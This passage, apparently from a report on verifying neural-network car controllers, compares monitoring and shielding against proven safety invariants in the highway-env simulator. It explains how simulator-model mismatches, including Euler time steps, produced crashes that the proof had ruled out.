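The researchers could not apply this proof to the networks supplied with the case study. In the specification, the action "brake" slows the car down. In the simulator's configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. After "brake", a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. The researchers therefore changed the configuration and trained a new network with two layers of 256 units.

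They then protected this network in two ways. "Monitoring" replaces a rejected action with the fallback, as VeriPhy does, while "shielding" picks the permitted action to which the network gives the highest score. According to the researchers' conference slides, 1,000 simulations of each version gave these average rewards and crash rates:

| Front car | Network alone | Monitoring | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
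| simulator's usual driver | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
| emergency braking | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

Shielding did not reduce reward with the usual driver, whereas monitoring reduced it by about 5%. All runs started in states that satisfied the invariant. The shield is based on justified speculative control, but the simulator differed so much from the model that justified speculative control would have stopped intervening in most states. The researchers therefore checked only whether the state satisfied the invariant, and had to loosen the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes exceeded them.

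For verification, they ran NCubeV on the unprotected network. In 3.6 hours it found 14,917 regions with unsafe decisions. Simulations from sample states in these regions produced 538 crashes with the usual driver and 3,593 with emergency braking. Braking would have prevented all 538. The network had not crashed in the 1,000 ordinary simulations with the usual driver, probably because the simulator starts from only a small part of the permitted states.

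The simulator's other cars also follow a model designed to study traffic jams, so they rarely brake hard. The controlled car always has its strongest brakes in the simulator, while the specification allows weaker ones. The network therefore had little chance to learn how much distance it needed.

A second network, with two layers of 16 units, was trained behind front cars that often made emergency stops. It completed 1,000 braking simulations without a crash, but verification found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes with the usual driver and 8,713 with emergency braking.

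### A crash that the proof ruled out

In 181 of the cases with the usual driver and 40 of those with emergency braking, the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start. The simulator's use of Euler steps caused this apparent contradiction of the theorem.

Suppose a car at 30 m/s follows another at 10 m/s and both brake at 5 m/s². They need 90 m and 10 m to stop, so a gap of 80.5 m is enough. If each simulation step lasts 0.1 s and uses the speed at its start, the simulated stopping distances are 91.5 m and 10.5 m. The rear car then needs a gap of 81 m, so it hits the front car in the simulation. With steps of 0.01 s, it needs a gap of only 80.1 m and doesn't crash. In the researchers' simulations, finer steps also removed the spurious crashes, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained.

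The model and the simulator differed in what "brake" does, how strong the brakes are, how other drivers behave and how the car moves between two time steps. None of these differences exposed an error in the proof. The researchers conclude that highway-env, in its current form, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They treated the model as correct because the written specification supported it, but they acknowledge that in other projects the error may be in the model, and there may be no specification to check it against.
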